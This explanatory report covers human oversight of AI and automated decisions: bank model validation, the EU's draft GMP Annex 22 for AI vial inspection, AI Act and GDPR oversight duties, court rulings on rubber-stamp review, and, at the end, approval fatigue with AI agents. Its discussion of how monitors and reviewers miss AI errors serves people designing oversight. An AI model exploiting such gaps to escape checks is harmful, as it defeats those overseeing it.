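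Alexander (May 2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered overall accountability more important than a human in the loop. They thought that having people check individual outputs was not an adequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, and that banks should instead make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have before they had the technology.

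The credit model supports their point, although it isn't generative. A loan officer who handled 300 of the bank's loans in a year would see about nine defaults instead of the predicted six. If the model were right, chance would still produce nine or more defaults in roughly one year in seven, so even a careful officer would have no reason to suspect it. Someone had to examine all 10,000 loans to find the fault.

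But accountability for the process can't replace checks on individual cases like Ana's. Merkeviciute, an official at another financial watchdog, wants people to check AI credit assessments at many points in a chain of AI processes, not just at the end, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026).

The Financial Stability Board's June consultation recommends that the staff who monitor an AI system after launch should not have helped to build it. It also says that human approval of every decision might be appropriate where accuracy matters more than speed, such as in approving a health insurance claim. Humans nominally approved Cigna's batch denials, so the board's further advice to investigate reviewers who always agree with the AI is important.

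### Does the structure prevent losses?

The evidence for separating these roles is thin. The 2011 letter and its replacement both rely on supervisory experience and feedback from banks, and neither gives figures showing that banks with independent validators lose less money. The agencies acknowledge in SR 26-2 that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

The best-known failure came about a year after SR 11-7, when JPMorgan Chase lost some $6 billion in 2012 on the "London Whale" trades. Osterrieder's course slides on model risk use it as an example of traders changing a risk model so that it reported less risk. Separate roles give little protection if a model's users can alter it or pressure those who do. Still, one failure doesn't show how many losses validators prevented at other banks, and those successes rarely become public.

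Comparing banks is difficult too, because a bank that spends heavily on validation may also lend more cautiously. Researchers could use the 2026 change to make a somewhat better comparison, by tracking the size of errors in default predictions at banks just above and just below $30 billion in assets, before and after April 2026. This comparison would still be rough, because smaller banks may keep their old practices and larger ones are free to relax theirs.

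A bank can measure part of the benefit of independent validation by recording when each alert occurred, when someone restricted the model, and how much the bank lent in between. At the invented bank, each quarter of delay would have added about $620,000 in unexpected losses. If its validators typically get a faulty model restricted within two weeks, while models without independent validators stay in use for six months, the bank can reasonably estimate how much the validators save. It should subtract the interest it would have earned on the loans it stopped making.

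## Drug manufacturing in the EU: data integrity rules applied to AI

European regulators now propose to extend their rules for drug manufacturing records to AI. Factories have to show that a medicine is safe largely through records of how they made it, because they rarely get feedback as clear as a bank gets when it compares its credit model's predictions with the defaults a year later. A patient who falls ill after an injection may have been ill already, and nobody may connect the illness with one bad vial.

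### Why factories need trustworthy records

Testing the finished product can't replace the records. A sterility test destroys the vial, so a factory can test only a few. If it tests 20 vials from a batch in which 1% are contaminated, there is an 82% chance that all 20 are clean. The factory therefore also relies on records showing, for example, that staff sterilised the equipment at the right temperature. Government inspectors visit only occasionally and depend on the same records.

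Good manufacturing practice (GMP), the set of rules for drug factories, therefore requires data integrity. Records have to be:

- Attributable. If five technicians share a password, nobody can establish which of them changed a setting.
- Complete. An analyst who measures purity three times, gets 94.6%, 94.8% and 95.1% against a minimum of 95%, and keeps only the last result has recorded a true number and hidden two failures.
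- Made at the time. A technician who fills in the night's temperatures from memory at 6 a.m. will probably write down what they should have been.
- Protected from alteration. Software does this partly with an audit trail, an automatic log of who changed what, when, and what the earlier value was.

In July 2025 the EU opened a consultation on three GMP texts. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* explains that the revised chapter on documentation covers images and video as well as text, and that the revised Annex 11, on computerised systems, strengthens the rules on audit trails, electronic signatures and security. Annex 22, on artificial intelligence, is new and is separate from the EU's AI Act, which has its own duties on data and logs.

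### A draft due to become final in 2027

The latest public version is still the July 2025 draft, available as *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates that helped write it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported in February that the draft had attracted about 1,300 comments and that the final document should appear by the end of the year. By June the expected date had moved to early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on data and AI. In *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026), the inspectors drafting the annex planned to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026.

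The annex isn't in force, so there are no inspection results or defect figures from factories that had to follow it, and there is little evidence of how its design would affect outcomes.

### Frozen models in critical uses

The draft applies to critical uses, those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these uses, a factory could use a machine-learning model only if it is static (it doesn't go on learning during use) and deterministic (identical inputs always produce identical outputs). Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

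Drapeau (2026) explains the reasoning behind such limits in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*. A past test result is evidence of how a system will perform only if the system is still sufficiently like the one that passed. This is easy to establish for a frozen, repeatable model, but the model can still be wrong. Michigan's fraud software, for example, applied fixed rules and would presumably have made the same wrong finding every time it processed the same file.

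Generative AI may still be used for non-critical work, such as drafting training slides, if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output suits its purpose. The draft calls this a human in the loop. It doesn't mention AI agents, but an agent built on a language model would also be excluded from critical work.

### Testing an AI that inspects vials

Suppose a manufacturer fills 100,000 vials of an injectable drug per batch, and about 20 of them contain glass particles. Inspectors look at each vial for ten seconds, which takes about 278 hours per batch. The manufacturer wants to use a camera and an AI model to sort the vials into "accept" and "reject" instead.

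Before testing starts, an expert in the inspection process must describe exactly what the model is for. The description covers common and rare variations in the camera images, such as air bubbles that look like particles, and any known limitations.

The same expert also sets the acceptance criteria before the test, so that nobody can loosen them after a disappointing result. The AI must do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the factory first has to measure how well its inspectors perform. Drapeau believes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people whose work they want to automate. This factory mixes known defective vials into the inspectors' work and finds that they catch 90% of those with glass particles and wrongly reject 1% of good vials. The AI must match or improve on both figures.

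Overall accuracy would be a useless criterion here. If glass particles were the only defect, a model that accepted every vial would miss all 20 and still be 99.98% accurate. The drafters therefore want the test data divided into subgroups, for example by type and severity of defect, with enough cases in each for a reliable result. If the model catches 19 of 20 vials with glass, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%, so the manufacturer can't tell whether it beats the inspectors. If it catches 380 of 400, the range is roughly 93% to 97%, which is enough to show that it does better than they do.

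The factory could collect 400 such vials from production, but it would need more than 20 batches, and the collection would lack the vials that inspectors had missed, so testing an AI on it would overstate the AI's performance. Making defective vials on purpose avoids this problem. Several experts or a laboratory test should then confirm what is wrong with each vial, because if a vial is mislabelled, a correct answer from the AI would be counted as a mistake.

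### Keeping the test vials from the developers

Developers must not have access to the test data. Suppose they try 20 versions of the model on the same 400 vials, and every version has a true catch rate of 90%. The scores will still vary by chance, and if the versions make independent errors, the best will score about 93%. The team would choose that version and report an improvement that doesn't exist. Banks guard against the same problem by having validators test a credit model on loans its developers haven't seen.

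Under the draft, the factory keeps the test data in one place with no copies elsewhere, restricts who can open it, and logs every access and change. It also records which data it used for testing, when and how many times, so a reviewer could discover the 20 attempts. Physical objects need the same care, because a model trained on photographs of a cracked vial might recognise that vial in testing by a scratch on the glass, without being able to find cracks in general.

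People who have had access to the test data shouldn't train the model. A small company may not have enough staff to separate these roles, so the drafters allow someone who might have seen the data to help train the model if they work with a colleague who hasn't.

During testing, the system should also record which features led to each decision, for instance with a heat map over the image. If the developers photographed all their cracked vials on a blue tray, the model may have learned to reject any vial on a blue tray. A reviewer who checks the heat maps before approving the test would see that they highlight the tray instead of the crack.

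### Who owns each duty

All staff need defined responsibilities and suitable access rights under the draft. It names process experts, quality assurance staff, data scientists and IT staff among those who should cooperate, but it doesn't allocate every duty to one of them. The vial factory could divide the work as follows:

| Duty | Owner | Main tasks | Kept from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Head of visual inspection | Approves the intended use and the acceptance criteria; decides whether a change requires a new test | Editing test data |
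| Data | Data steward in the quality control laboratory | Stores the test vials and images; arranges the checks on labels; records each use | Training the model |
| System access | IT administrator | Gives each person an individual account; protects the audit trail; looks for unauthorised changes to the model | Approving their own access |
| Quality release | Qualified Person | Decides whether each batch may be sold | Changing the model's settings |
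| Periodic review | Quality assurance manager | Compares results each quarter by defect, production line and shift; removes access that people no longer need | Running the inspection line |

EU law requires an expert called the Qualified Person to certify each batch before sale. For the AI-inspected batches, this person would want to see how many vials were rejected, any alarms, and any changes to the equipment since the last batch. Signing a summary that lacked this information would resemble the batch signing at Cigna.

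The last column matters as much as the others, because it limits what any one person could change unnoticed.

### A brighter lamp

The model passes its test. It catches 95% of the vials with glass particles and wrongly rejects 0.5% of good ones. It marks another 0.3% as "undecided" because its confidence is too low, a category the draft suggests considering. An inspector examines these 300 undecided vials per batch in about 50 minutes.

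Some months later, a technician replaces a worn lamp with a brighter one. The glare hides small particles, and the model now detects only 80% of the vials contaminated with glass. About three more contaminated vials per batch pass inspection than before.

Change control covers the whole process as well as the software, so the technician would have had to register the lamp before fitting it. The head of visual inspection would then have decided whether to test again, and would have had to justify in writing a decision not to. Retesting is easy because the factory has kept the 400 vials and can run them past the new lamp. Swedish screening researchers can't retest this way because they have only stored mammograms.

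If the technician tells nobody, monitoring has to catch the problem. The draft requires factories to track the model's performance and the data it receives. The average brightness of the images would jump on the first day. Rejections might fall from about 520 per batch to 350, far below the range of roughly 475 to 565 expected from chance alone. The alert should go to quality assurance as well as production. The factory would then hold back unsold batches, inspect them again, and consider recalling those already sold.

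Periodic review can catch errors that look reasonable one at a time. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes an example from a consultant's client. The client's AI tool classified deviations (departures from normal procedure) by risk, and the quality team approved each classification. When reviewers compared several months of results by site, they found that the tool had never rated a deviation at one site as high-risk. That site did packaging, but the model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products. It gave deviations a low or medium score when their descriptions lacked words such as "sterile". The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before using the tool at a site it wasn't trained on. The account comes from one consultant and gives no error counts, but it is among the few reports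 of such a review catching a real fault.

### When a person's review replaces testing

A factory may test a model less thoroughly if the model only advises a person who makes the decision. If the factory does so, the description of the intended use must include that person's responsibility, and the factory must monitor the person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process and keep records of the reviews. For critical processes with a lightly tested model, the factory may have to check every output.

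Checking every output isn't worthwhile for vials, because it would take 278 hours of inspection per batch, the work that the AI was meant to save. The inspectors would also be looking for 20 bad vials among 100,000 after the AI had classified them, and people often miss rare targets. Individual review is practical for a tool that classifies 20 deviations a week, but the packaging site shows that it isn't enough.

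The requirement to monitor the reviewer is the best part of this arrangement. California's law on insurance denials requires a qualified reviewer but doesn't require monitoring of how well that reviewer performs. However, the draft doesn't set a minimum catch rate, so a factory could monitor its reviewers and still accept poor performance.

### The industry's objections

The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) wants manufacturers to be allowed to use adaptive models and generative AI in critical work if a rigorous risk assessment justifies it. It argues that a ban will hold back innovation and that suitable metrics exist for generative systems, such as how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

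ISPE also objects to sorting every use into critical or non-critical, since risk comes in degrees, and reasonably complains that the draft never defines "direct impact". An AI that rejects vials clearly has a direct impact, but it's hard to say whether one that summarises the batch record for the Qualified Person does, even though a bad batch could be sold if the summary omits an alarm.

ISPE also complains that the draft prescribes methods where it should state only goals. For example, it accepts that test data must be independent but wants to delete the two suggested methods for ensuring this. That objection is weaker, because the drafters present the methods as options. ISPE would also let automated monitoring flag unusual outputs for expert review instead of having people check everything. That would save a great deal of time, but a monitor that looks for low confidence will miss mistakes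 the model makes with high confidence. Having experts also check a random sample of unflagged outputs would help.

Drapeau expects the ban to soften but explains why the draft's controls fit language models badly. A factory can't prove that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. A model's explanation of its answer is more output, which may not describe how it reached the answer. A high probability for the next word doesn't mean the statement is true. A vendor can change a model it hosts without the factory knowing. Relying on a vendor's word is already a problem with ordinary software. ISPE recounts an inspection of a clinical trial at a major drug company, where inspectors found that nobody had validated a critical system because the company had accepted its cloud vendor's assurances.

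### What the regulators have changed so far

EMA hasn't published a revised text, so none of these objections has yet led to a confirmed change. The drafters had finished reviewing the comments by April 2026, and a major theme was that the annex shouldn't ban particular technologies outright, according to *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026). Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, said in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026) that the drafters were considering judging a model by its impact and how well a factory can reduce the risks, instead of by whether it is deterministic. They were also considering requests for a section on training data and bias. The present draft is much more detailed about test data.

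In the summer EMA held a two-day workshop on generative AI. The questions for it, listed in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, included what human oversight is still needed when a system has technical guardrails, and whether some critical decisions would be unsafe to leave to any combination of oversight and guardrails. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists experts from industry associations to lead all six topics on the open day. These experts know the factories best, but their associations' members also want the ban relaxed, so independent evidence on how often guardrails fail would be particularly useful to the drafters.

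A rule based on risk would suit the many uses that are neither trivial nor critical. It would also let each company judge the risk of its own system, as US banks now judge which of their models are material. It would probably rely more on human reviewers, since language models can't easily meet the draft's other controls. Drapeau describes an April 2026 warning letter in which the US Food and Drug Administration criticised a manufacturer for using AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

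## European law on who must oversee and what counts as human involvement

Two EU laws govern human oversight of decisions about people in most sectors. The AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to build and run certain systems so that people can oversee them, but those duties don't apply yet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and restricts important decisions that software makes about a person without real human involvement. An organisation can follow one law and break the other. For example, a bank could follow the AI Act by training its staff and installing a stop button, but break the GDPR by refusing thousands of loans without anyone reviewing the applications.

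### Who does what under the AI Act

The oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists among these software that sorts CVs, manages workers, scores exams or rates people's credit, as well as safety-related AI in products such as surgical robots. The Act divides the duties between provider and deployer. One organisation can be both under the Act's definitions, which are reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so a bank that builds and uses its own credit model has both sets of duties.

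The European Commission's online edition of the amended Act sets out the provider's duties on data in Article 10, oversight in Article 14, accuracy and security in Article 15, and quality management in Article 17. Most of the deployer's duties are in Article 26.

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Use relevant, representative data for training and testing, as free of errors as possible, and check them for bias (Article 10) | Make sure the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative (Article 26) |
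| Logs | Build in automatic logging and keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Articles 12 and 19) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 26) |
| Accuracy and cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate level of both throughout the system's life (Article 15) | Monitor the system; suspend it and report if it may present a risk (Article 26) |
| Quality management | Keep written procedures for testing, data, changes and incidents, and set out which staff are responsible (Article 17) | Take measures to ensure that staff follow the provider's instructions (Article 26) |
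| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14) | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) |

In Ana's case, the provider would be responsible for a text-recognition module that often misread payslips. The bank would be responsible for giving her application to a loan officer who knew about such mistakes and could act on them. Neither duty clearly covers the single wrong figure in her file, because input data can be relevant and representative without being correct. The GDPR does cover it, because it requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. Banks can also comply with the monitoring duty more easily than other deployers, since they meet it by following the governance rules in EU financial law.

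If a system poses no significant risk, its provider may conclude that it isn't high-risk even though its use is on the list. New York employers can similarly exempt their own hiring tools, but European providers have less discretion. They must document their reasoning and register the system, and they can't exempt software that profiles people, so most tools for ranking applicants wouldn't qualify.

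### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 applies to the provider, which must deliver a system that allows the deployer's overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
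- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The physicians in the heart-sound trial had the fourth ability, since they could ignore the AI at any time. But they lacked the first, because the only accuracy figure they had was out of date, and the power to override an output is little use to someone who can't tell when to use it.

Article 14 requires oversight measures that fit the system's risks and autonomy. It does not require a human in the loop, so a person who monitors the system from "on the loop" can satisfy it without seeing any case before the decision takes effect.

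The second of the five abilities is odd because the law makes the provider responsible for what the deployer's employees keep in mind. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the uneven split of responsibility for automation bias between provider and deployer, and argue that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. For example, a provider can print a warning in the manual, but the deployer might then give each overseer only fifteen seconds per case. A warning may not help much anyway, since one didn't make the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment more careful.

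It is also hard to check whether a company has complied. Traditional compliance tests don't easily fit a requirement for effective human oversight, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). An inspector can press the stop button and see whether the system stops, but can't observe whether an overseer is aware of her own bias. Planted test cases would show how often she catches wrong advice, but the Act doesn't set a minimum catch rate.

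### Two people for biometric identification

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. This rule doesn't cover unlocking a phone with one's face, because the phone only checks whether the user is who she claims to be.

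Suppose a stadium is allowed to compare 50,000 visitors with a list of banned fans, and the software wrongly matches one visitor in a thousand. That produces 50 false matches. A guard who mistakenly confirms 20% of them would stop ten innocent people. If a second guard with the same error rate judged independently and both had to confirm a match, they would stop $50 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 2$. But if the second guard saw the first one's answer and went along with half of the mistakes, they would stop five. The second check would also let more banned fans in, because two independent guards who each recognise 90% of the real matches would both confirm only 81%.

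"Separately" is therefore the most important word in the rule. In its 2025 analysis of human oversight, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) distinguishes a sequential check, in which the second person reviews the first one's decision, from a parallel one, in which neither knows what the other decided. The parallel form reduces the influence of the first judgement. A deployer that shows the second guard a screen reading "confirmed by colleague" would lose much of that benefit.

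EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Some exceptions make sense because border officers may have only seconds to act, but a false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### New dates, and an exception for older systems

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them:

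- The rules for most listed uses, including hiring, managing workers and credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027.
- The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Medical devices belong in this group, so this is normally the date for software that scores mammograms.

The new regulation left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but softened a general duty to train staff in AI. Organisations now have to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level. The people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must still be competent.

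The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. These matter because a provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still developing the rest. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only provided more time. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive. Someone whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects in 2027 might instead object that the delay left them with too little protection.

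The exception for older systems may matter more than the delay. If a provider has sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The exception also covers deployers, so a company could buy a CV-sorting tool in 2029 that was first sold in 2027 and have no duty under Article 26 to assign a competent overseer. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but private employers have no such deadline. Most software changes often enough that the exception will eventually end. Until then, vendors have a reason to describe every update as minor, as they do under New York's audit law.

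### When is a decision solely automated?

For now, the main EU-wide protection is Article 22 of the GDPR. Its first paragraph, reproduced in Fieldfisher's *Automated individual decision making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

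Article 22 covers more kinds of software than the AI Act, which defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so Michigan's fraud software and Cigna's code-matching would probably fall outside the Act if they operated in Europe. Article 22 would clearly apply to Michigan's fraud findings, which were fully automated, but Cigna's denials would be a harder case because a doctor signed each one.

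In guidelines finalised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by having a person click a button. They wrote that oversight must be more than a token gesture, that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that they should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines aren't binding on courts, and two sets of rulings in 2023 had a larger effect.

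### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that rates consumers' creditworthiness and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method but kept the weightings secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

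If that were right, OQ would have had no way to get the score explained, because the lender that made the decision couldn't explain it and SCHUFA, which could, hadn't made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in December 2023, in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21. It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court relied on the German judges' finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects.

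A bank therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee review the score before the letter goes out if that employee nearly always follows it. The court didn't specify how often is too often, and the answer depends on which cases one counts. Suppose a loan officer handles 1,000 applications. She accepts all 800 recommendations to approve and follows 170 of the 200 recommendations to decline. She agrees with the software 97% of the time overall but only 85% when it recommends declining. The 85% figure is closer to what the court considered.

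A high rate of agreement can also result from accurate scores. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS suggests treating a system as automated by default where its operators rely heavily on its recommendations, and organising the oversight accordingly. This is a cautious rule for designing a process, which the EDPS doesn't present as an interpretation of the law.

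### Uber and Ola: who looked at the driver's case?

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on several claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, whose European operations were based in the Netherlands. Uber had closed some of the drivers' accounts because its software detected signs of fraud. The drivers wanted to know how Uber reached those decisions, and they were entitled to more information if the decisions were solely automated.

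Uber replied that specialists on its risk team investigated suspected fraud, and that two of them had to agree before the company closed an account. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber hadn't shown that the human involvement was much more than a symbolic act. For instance, it hadn't explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. The appeal court ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the automated decisions.

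The two courts differed mainly over evidence. The lower court was satisfied that a review team existed, while the appeal court wanted to know what the team contributed. An organisation that relies on its reviewers should therefore keep records that would convince a sceptical judge, showing, for example, what each reviewer opened, how long she spent on it and why she agreed. Requiring two signatures, as Uber said it did, adds little if neither person really reviews the decision.

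The Ola ruling concerned less drastic decisions. Ola used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles of its drivers to allocate work. The court treated these as automated decisions too and ordered Ola to disclose information about them. Rules that require a person to approve dismissals don't help a driver who gets slightly worse rides every day without any manager approving it, though that driver may lose as much money as one whose account is closed for a month.

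### The UK rules since February 2026

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) has now replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Parallel rules for the police, set out in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), took effect the same day.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision, which Article 22 did not, as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 22A*). The standard is close to the older one. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local councils that describes the law before the change, called for review that was timely, meaningful, competent and more than a token gesture.

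The consequences of failing the test have changed much more. In the EU, an organisation whose reviewers don't count as human involvement needs one of the three exceptions. In the UK, it can generally go ahead on other legal grounds unless the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, for which Article 22B keeps stricter conditions. Article 22C, whose text is in *Rights of the data subject*, requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. In March 2026, the data protection regulator, the ICO, added a section on these safeguards to its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*

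Article 22D lets a government minister specify by regulation whether a given type of process involves a person meaningfully. This could help organisations if the regulations described good practice in detail. But a minister could also declare that a weak process counts as meaningful involvement, and the people affected would then lose the safeguards.

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a stricter view in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's conclusion that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop isn't enough. The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on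 that view in the time available.

The committee's standard would be hard to meet if taken literally, because physicians in the heart-sound trial gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's advice. This happened even when they had judged the recordings first. It would be more realistic to require reviewers to look at evidence that the system didn't produce. The committee's recommendations, which include prior approval for high-risk systems, aren't law.

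### A manager with 200 dismissals a day

These laws, rulings and guidelines suggest four tests of whether a person is really involved in a decision. A hypothetical delivery platform illustrates them. Its software flags couriers for suspected fraud, and a manager must approve every dismissal. She approves about 200 a day.

| Test | Main basis | What would count in the manager's favour |
|---|---|---|
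| Authority | 2018 guidelines, AI Act Article 26 | She can keep a courier's account open without anyone's permission, and the platform doesn't penalise her for it |
| Competence | 2018 guidelines, AI Act Article 26, Uber ruling | She knows how the software detects fraud and has seen examples of its mistakes |
| Information | 2018 guidelines, UK committee | She sees the trip records and the courier's explanation as well as the fraud score |
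| Real influence | SCHUFA judgment, UK Article 22A | Her decisions depart from the software's in at least some of the cases where it is wrong |

The platform may well pass the first two tests, since the reviewer's contract could give her full authority and she might be an experienced fraud investigator. The third depends on her screen, which might also be good, with all the records one click away.

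She still has at most 2.4 minutes per case if she works eight hours without a break. In that time she can read a score and a short summary, but she can't compare GPS records with delivery times or ask a courier whether his phone lost its signal in a tunnel. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, 200 cases take about 67 hours, so the platform would need nine managers working eight-hour days. Time isn't one of the four tests, but she needs enough of it to use her authority, her competence and the records.

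The platform could argue that most of the cases are obvious. To test this, it could pick 100 of her approvals at random and have someone else investigate them fully. If 12 of the couriers turned out to be innocent, she would be approving about 24 wrongful dismissals a day, which would be strong evidence that her involvement makes little difference. If all 100 were guilty, the software would look very accurate, but the platform still couldn't tell whether she would have noticed a mistake.

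On these facts, a European court would probably treat the dismissals as solely automated, particularly if the platform had no records of what she considered. The platform would then have to argue that automated dismissal was necessary for its contracts with couriers, which seems difficult when nine managers could do the job. It would also have to offer human intervention afterwards.

The EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. The people who oversee the platform's automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. The AI Act expressly allows laws that protect workers more strongly than it does. Of all the rules discussed here, the ban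 on reprisals is probably the most useful to an overseer, because the authority to override decisions is of little use to someone who expects to lose her job for using it.

In the UK, the platform could stop pretending that she reviews the cases and instead dismiss couriers automatically, tell them so, and have staff examine the cases of those who object. If a fifth objected, staff would have 40 cases a day, which is about 13 hours of work, enough for two people. This might be better for a courier who objects, since someone would spend 20 minutes on his case instead of two. But he would have no income while he waited, and innocent couriers who didn't understand the notice or had given up would get no review. The platform could avoid much of this harm by asking for the courier's explanation before closing the account, except where customers are in danger.

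### Responsibility without control

The manager didn't build the fraud software, choose its threshold or set her own workload. If the platform turns out to have dismissed thousands of innocent couriers, her name will be on every decision. Critics of oversight rules worry that the law creates this role for people who can't prevent the harm.

The EDPS compares such overseers to pilots. Investigators who blame a crash on "pilot error" can overlook poor training, confusing controls and pressure from the airline. If an overseer misses an alert, the EDPS would first ask why there were so many alerts and whether the procedures allowed her to act in time. It also quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then give the operator the impossible task of checking that it is working.

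McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, objects that the AI Act requires an overseer but nobody explains who this should be or how to do the work. She writes that companies often give the job to senior staff they had laid off and then rehired as contractors. Her article is an opinion piece, and she gives no figures for how often this happens. But a contractor whom the company can drop at short notice is in a weak position to stop its software.

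The objection is only partly fair. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the deployer must provide the training, authority and support, and under the GDPR, the organisation is responsible for the decision. The fines fall on companies, and under the AI Act they can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of these duties. The manager could use Article 26 to argue for a smaller caseload, because "necessary support" should surely include enough time. Her employer can still blame her internally, although the law doesn't encourage this.

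The objection is stronger for deployers. A small company that buys a hiring tool can't inspect the model or correct its training data, and may learn about a fault only if the provider reports it. It can stop using the tool, which is a real power if it still has staff who can do the work by hand. Crick treats control as a property of the whole arrangement, including the information that reaches the overseer and the rules that allow her to act. On that view, an override button alone doesn't give the manager or her employer control.

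The EDPS describes principles that Laux developed from the idea that institutions should be built to withstand error and self-interest. Organisations would have to justify using the system at all, rotate overseers or limit their terms, have several people share decisions, and publish the results of tests of their oversight. Affected people could challenge the organisation in court. These measures move responsibility towards those who decided to use the system, but they are expensive and would be excessive for a tool that only sorts applications by date.

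An easier step for any deployer is to set a maximum number of cases per overseer and add a third button, beside "approve" and "reject", for cases the overseer hasn't had the time or information to judge. Pressing it would hold the decision and send the case to the person who sets the caseload. With that button, the platform's manager would probably hold well over 100 of her 200 cases on the first day, and her employer could no longer claim that she had reviewed them.

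## AI agents: which actions need a person's approval

An AI agent carries out a task through a long series of actions, such as opening files, running commands and sending messages, and it chooses most of them itself. A single task can generate 200 approval requests, as many as the delivery platform's manager had to handle in a day.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to move a shop's customer records to a new system. If an employee spends 30 seconds approving each action, she needs 100 minutes, and the agent has to wait for her at every step. Checking only the result might take her ten minutes, but the agent may already have deleted the old records at step 40. A mistake is also more likely in a longer task. If each action independently has a 99% chance of being right, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 is wrong.

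### Why approval becomes a habit

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. The person who approves an agent's actions is usually also its user, so she is trying to finish her own work while checking for harm. The agent produces plans, tool choices and intermediate results faster than she can read them. Most requests are routine, so she starts approving them without much thought, which the paper calls approval fatigue. She also does less of the work herself and gradually loses the skill needed to recognise a bad step.

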